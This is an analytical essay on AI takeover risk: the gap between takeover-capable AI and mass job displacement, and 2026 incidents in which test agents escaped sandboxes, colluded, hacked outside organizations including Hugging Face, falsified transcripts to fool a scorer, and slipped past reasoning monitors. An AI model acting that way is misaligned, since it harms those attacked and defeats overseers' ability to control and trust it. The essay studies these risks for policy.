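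The critique gives convincing reason to doubt that the process would be smooth or happen everywhere at once, but less convincing reason to expect people to win. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. He also accepts that the gradual scenarios might unfold largely as described for a long time before unrest broke out, and that an AI might attempt a takeover whatever the public thought.

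Most of Jedlička's historical examples are about people defending their livelihoods. People who still have jobs, and who like the AI that advises them, have much less reason to revolt. Disempowerment through advice and decisions could therefore meet less resistance than disempowerment through unemployment. Jedlička also mentions that people often push back when they feel their freedom is restricted, but they may not feel restricted by an adviser they choose to consult.

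### Earlier or later than mass displacement?

In early 2025, thezvi quoted an estimate by the AI researcher Davidad that people might permanently lose control within 1–5 years, through economic competition or AI's psychological hold over them. Davidad thought extinction was 10–20 years away, because robotics is difficult. On that view, people could permanently lose control while they were still doing nearly all physical work.

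People will probably lose a good deal of influence before they lose most of their jobs, because AI can spread faster as an adviser than as a replacement for workers. That loss is much harder to make permanent while people still do most of the work, because a general strike could bring a country to a halt even if every minister and manager deferred to AI. Workers would have to want to strike and be able to organize, and AI could interfere with both by shaping what they believe and watching what they do. But Sharma and colleagues found nothing close to that degree of influence, and most governments would need years to build the necessary surveillance.

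Gradual disempowerment can therefore begin before mass job displacement, though it may not become irreversible until roughly when that displacement happens. It could even stay reversible well after that if property and votes continue to give people power for a while.

Suppose takeover-capable AI arrives in 2032, AI makes most important decisions by 2033, and most jobs are gone by 2037, but people could still reverse course until 2042. The takeover window runs from 2032 to 2037, and people are already losing control gradually for four of those five years. But a sudden takeover could happen at any point in the ten years before gradual disempowerment becomes permanent. That period would shrink to three years if AI advice and surveillance made a general strike impossible by 2035.

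## Does a human-run economy make sudden takeover harder or easier?

If AI capable of takeover arrived while people still did most of the work, those people might be able to stop a takeover, because they would operate the power stations, trucks and weapons and could refuse to cooperate. But an economy that looked normal would give them little reason to watch for a takeover. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents broke into other organizations' computers during tests, and the agents' developers took between nine days and about seven months to find out.

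The takeover date depends on the state of the world as well as on the AI. It comes later if people are harder to overpower and sooner if they are unprepared.

### Why people at work get in the way

An AI that broke into an electricity company's network might be able to cut off a city's power, but engineers could drive to the substations and restore it by hand. If robots did the maintenance, the AI might control them too.

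AI also has few formal powers in an economy that people run. Suppose a company lets AI draft payments but requires a clerk to approve them. A misaligned AI trying to take the company's money would have to deceive the clerk or hack the bank. If the company had put the AI in charge of payments, the AI could send the money itself. An AI that already controlled payrolls, police dispatch and supply contracts would need far less hacking to take over.

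Each person whose cooperation the AI needs is another chance for its plan to fail. If the plan requires ten people, and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing and raising the alarm, the chance that all ten go along is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With three people, it is 51%. But their decisions might not be independent. If they all get convincing orders from their usual bosses, perhaps none will object.

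The biggest advantage of a human-run economy is probably that people can switch AI off without doing much harm. A hospital where AI does 2% of the work could manage without it for a month while someone investigated a suspicious alert. If AI did 60% of the work, switching it off might kill patients, so staff would want to be very sure the threat was real first.

### Why a normal-looking economy could be dangerous

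People can't refuse to cooperate with a takeover they don't know about, and if AI has displaced few workers, they may conclude that there is nothing to look for. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra described a panel on which seven or eight of about ten speakers thought that AI able to do everything humans can would probably exist by 2030. Eight of the ten or so also thought that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she pressed them, some said that such AI more or less existed already. Cotra thinks people conclude from this that very capable AI isn't a big deal, since it has supposedly arrived and not much has changed. The longer the displacement gap lasts, the more reasonable that conclusion will seem. A government looking at ordinary employment figures would also struggle to justify expensive precautions.

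Developers publish test results when they release a model, so a company with a comfortable lead could use a much better model internally without telling anyone. Cotra would like companies to publish their best internal scores every three months or so, whether or not they have a new product. She also wants to know what share of code changes AI both writes and reviews, as a measure of how much authority people have handed over. She prefers publication to confidential reports to the government, because a small government office might not interpret the evidence quickly enough or persuade anyone to act on it.

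Slow adoption also affects defenders. A bank or water company that hasn't adopted AI would have to rely on human staff and older software to defend itself against an AI. Restricted releases of AI models keep the most dangerous hacking abilities away from criminals, but also from most of the organizations that criminals attack.

The most serious problem is that a human-run economy offers the least protection inside the few AI companies that run the strongest systems, where a takeover would probably start. These companies already use AI far more than other businesses do. If an AI quietly weakened its developer's security or tampered with the next model, workers elsewhere, such as engineers at a power station, couldn't do much about it. Few people outside the company would have an AI good enough to check for this.

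### How long did people take to notice the 2026 incidents?

The largest incident began with a test of how well AI models could attack software. OpenAI meant its agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to communicate with each other and get online, and from July 11 to 13 they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

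The first signs had appeared in late May, when one of OpenAI's teams noticed unauthorized communication and internet access. The people who handled a related security problem on July 5 didn't know how significant this was. They fixed what they could see and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. A security alert on July 19 led to an investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day, after Hugging Face had already announced the break-in.

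Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to three organizations during tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. Two of the organizations hadn't noticed, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed.

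| Incident | When it began | When the developer found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | 9 days |
| Three Claude incidents | April for the earliest | July 24 | About 3 months for the earliest |
| Fourth Claude incident | January | August | About 7 months |

People acted quickly once they knew. OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day of the alert. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it began its review and identified the first three incidents the day after. But people were slow to notice, which is a problem for the idea that workers could stop a takeover by walking out or pulling plugs.

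Hugging Face defended itself better by using AI of its own. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says AI helped detect the intrusion, and AI agents then analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. But the leading commercial models refused to help, because their safeguards couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The company had to run GLM-5.2, a publicly downloadable model, instead, and a less technical company might not have known how to do that.

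A real takeover attempt might take longer to notice than these delays suggest. The agents weren't trying very hard to hide from people, and an AI that wanted to stay hidden from its developer would presumably be harder to catch. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, but on a small scale and to fool an automated scorer. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal anything.

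In another way, the delays look pessimistic, because OpenAI already had software that monitored agents' written reasoning but wasn't running it on these tests. The company says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved the monitor after studying this incident, so it might do worse on the next one. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards, and they would have missed the company's most worrying incident because the model had reasoned that it was in a simulation and the monitors treated that as true.

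### Why this isn't evidence that AI could take over

These agents showed that they could get past technical barriers and cooperate without anyone telling them to. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". But controlling a country is much harder than breaking into a company.

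The agents' aims were narrow. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could pass tasks that were impossible to do properly. According to OpenAI, most already had the right answer and carried on because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. They gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face. A Hugging Face investigator told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

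The agents also had an unusually easy setting. They didn't have to win over an army, keep the electricity on or hold power for a week. OpenAI ran the tests without many of the protections it gives its customers. In a later experiment, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software made agents over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems. The agents in the original tests depended on computers that OpenAI controlled, so the company could end their runs and lock away the model. Nobody has shown that these agents could have survived a determined effort to remove them.

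The Claude incidents are even weaker evidence. Each run involved a single copy of Claude, with no sign of a goal beyond the assigned exercise, and the first three incidents relied on basic techniques. Anthropic first described the incidents as mainly operational failures, but later decided this was too generous because its models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had been reckless about the harm they might do. The models' behavior matters for whether future AI will be misaligned, but it is little evidence of whether this AI could seize power.

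Most of this evidence comes from the companies whose systems misbehaved. METR's work is a useful check, but its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could study and could redact information it had not made public. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Having more AI systems might make the world safer if they keep one another in check, but they might also help one another misbehave. The METR report describes both behaviors. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated, though OpenAI had not meant them to, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. I expect systems from different developers to check one another somewhat better than copies of the same model would, but these incidents don't show whether they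 would.

### Three ways to change the window

Governments and companies could shorten a takeover window by bringing forward the displacement date (D) or by delaying the takeover date (X). The table shows three policies with invented dates.

| Policy | X | D | Window | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2032 | 2038 | 6 years | |
| Faster adoption everywhere | 2032 | 2035 | 3 years | Gradual disempowerment comes sooner |
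| Faster adoption of defensive AI | 2034 | 2038 | 4 years | Defenders have to trust AI |
| Slower frontier development | 2035 | 2039 | 4 years | The benefits of better AI come later |

**Faster adoption everywhere** shortens the window most in this example, but I think it is the worst of the three as a defense against takeover. It closes the window by removing the human workers who were an obstacle, and a misaligned AI could still seize power afterwards. It might also make each remaining year more dangerous. If it shortened the window from six years to three but raised the yearly chance of takeover from 2% to 5%, the total chance would rise from about 11% to about 14%. More sales would also give AI companies more money to train better models, which could bring X forward.

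A better argument for early adoption is that people would learn from it. Forethought calls the path where superintelligence arrives in a world much like today's "unusually perilous". If AI agents had already spread through the economy, people would have practice managing them, and governments might be richer and more willing to pay for safety. But Forethought also warns that the same changes could leave a growing class of unemployed people, with small elites making important decisions out of sight. A society could also get a good deal of useful experience with AI long before AI had automated half of all work.

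**Defensive AI** has a more direct effect, because X depends on how well the world can defend itself. Hugging Face's experience suggests that it can work. So do Anthropic's tests, in which software that blocks dangerous actions before they happen reliably caught the behavior from the company's own incidents. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity within 30 minutes unless they can show that the alert was false. If companies outside the AI industry had similar defenses, an AI would have to be considerably more capable to take over.

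However, defenses also take time to be adopted. Suppose an AI finds 10,000 flaws in the software that runs power grids and writes repairs for all of them in a week. The grids are no safer until electricity companies install the repairs, and some will want to test them for a year. An attacker can exploit the flaws without waiting for the companies' approval. Governments might therefore do more good by helping hospitals and utilities adopt security tools than by encouraging AI use in general.

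**Slower frontier development** delays X, while companies can keep adopting existing models. D would probably move later too, but by less, so the window would shrink. If both dates moved by three years, the window would open later but stay the same length. That could still be worthwhile if people used the extra years to prepare.

### Cotra's plan to use early AI for protection

Cotra expects a short period, perhaps a year, between AI automating AI research and AI that people can't control. She proposes that companies use that time to move as much AI labor as possible from building better AI to protecting people from it. The AIs would work on alignment, fix software vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them, and develop defenses against engineered diseases. They might also help people reason better and help hostile countries reach agreements.

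Cotra defends asking a dangerous technology to make itself safe by arguing that people have often done something similar. Cars made it easier for criminals to get away, but the police got cars too. She admits that the police had much longer than a year to adapt.

The plan depends on several things going right:

- The period has to last long enough for people to notice it and act. If AI went from automating research to overwhelming superintelligence in a few days, there would be no time.
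- The AI has to be good at protective work. An AI that excelled at making other AIs learn faster might be useless at diplomacy or medicine. Cotra is more hopeful about alignment research, because much of it resembles the ordinary AI research that these systems would already be doing.
- People have to get honest work from AI that they don't fully trust. A misaligned AI would have reason to sabotage biological defenses as well as alignment research, since both would make a takeover harder. If people check everything, they slow the work down. If they don't, they may hand the AI the power to take over.

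AI could design a better mask overnight, but factories would need much longer to make billions of them. Cotra therefore suggests building stockpiles of protective equipment and other physical defenses beforehand.

Companies might also not follow through. Cotra says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have some version of this plan, but Wiblin notes that none has promised a particular share of its AI labor. Even a generous promise could leave AI improving faster than before. If AI does ten times as much research as a company's human staff did, and the company moves 80% of that to protective work, the remaining 20% still does twice as much research on making AI more capable as the staff used to do in total.

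So Cotra's plan works better alongside a slowdown. She hopes companies would pause just before such an acceleration, because twelve months probably wouldn't be enough.

### The 2026 calls to slow down

AI companies slowed some of their work in 2026. OpenAI paused some training of models intended for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In August, it said that many tests and training runs involving Astra would stay paused until they met stricter security rules. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic then became the second of the leading developers to disclose a pause. Anthropic had stopped its higher-risk training on unreleased models for several weeks.

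A few weeks make little difference to a window that might last years, though they gave the companies time to install monitoring that should have been there already. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes this sort of pacing, in which one company puts safety ahead of speed, from pacing across the whole industry. It calls for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for industry-wide pacing as soon as possible. A company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one, and without verification each company would suspect the others of carrying on in secret.

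In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, developed the idea in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match the commitment, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Leading companies could benefit from rules that make it harder for others to catch up, so their support doesn't prove that the idea is good.

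Others disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns on its own initiative, ETV Bharat reported in September 2026. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported that month. Zuckerberg's example shows that a company can hold back without being told to, but it doesn't show that every company will.

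Part of the disagreement may be about how fast AI will change the world if nobody interferes. Cotra has found that people who want to speed AI up often expect its benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread and would like them to take 35. Those who want to slow it down expect upheaval within a few years, or even weeks, and would like it to take perhaps ten years. The speeds the two groups want are closer than their slogans suggest. Both could be partly right if AI improves quickly inside AI companies and spreads slowly everywhere else. In that case, it would make sense both to slow frontier development and to speed up useful adoption.

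By early October 2026, there was still no binding agreement on the pace of AI development. The Press Trust of India reported in September that OpenAI had again paused training of its most capable models after another agent got around its internet restrictions, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. The Associated Press described it as covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, none of which limits how quickly a company can develop more capable AI.
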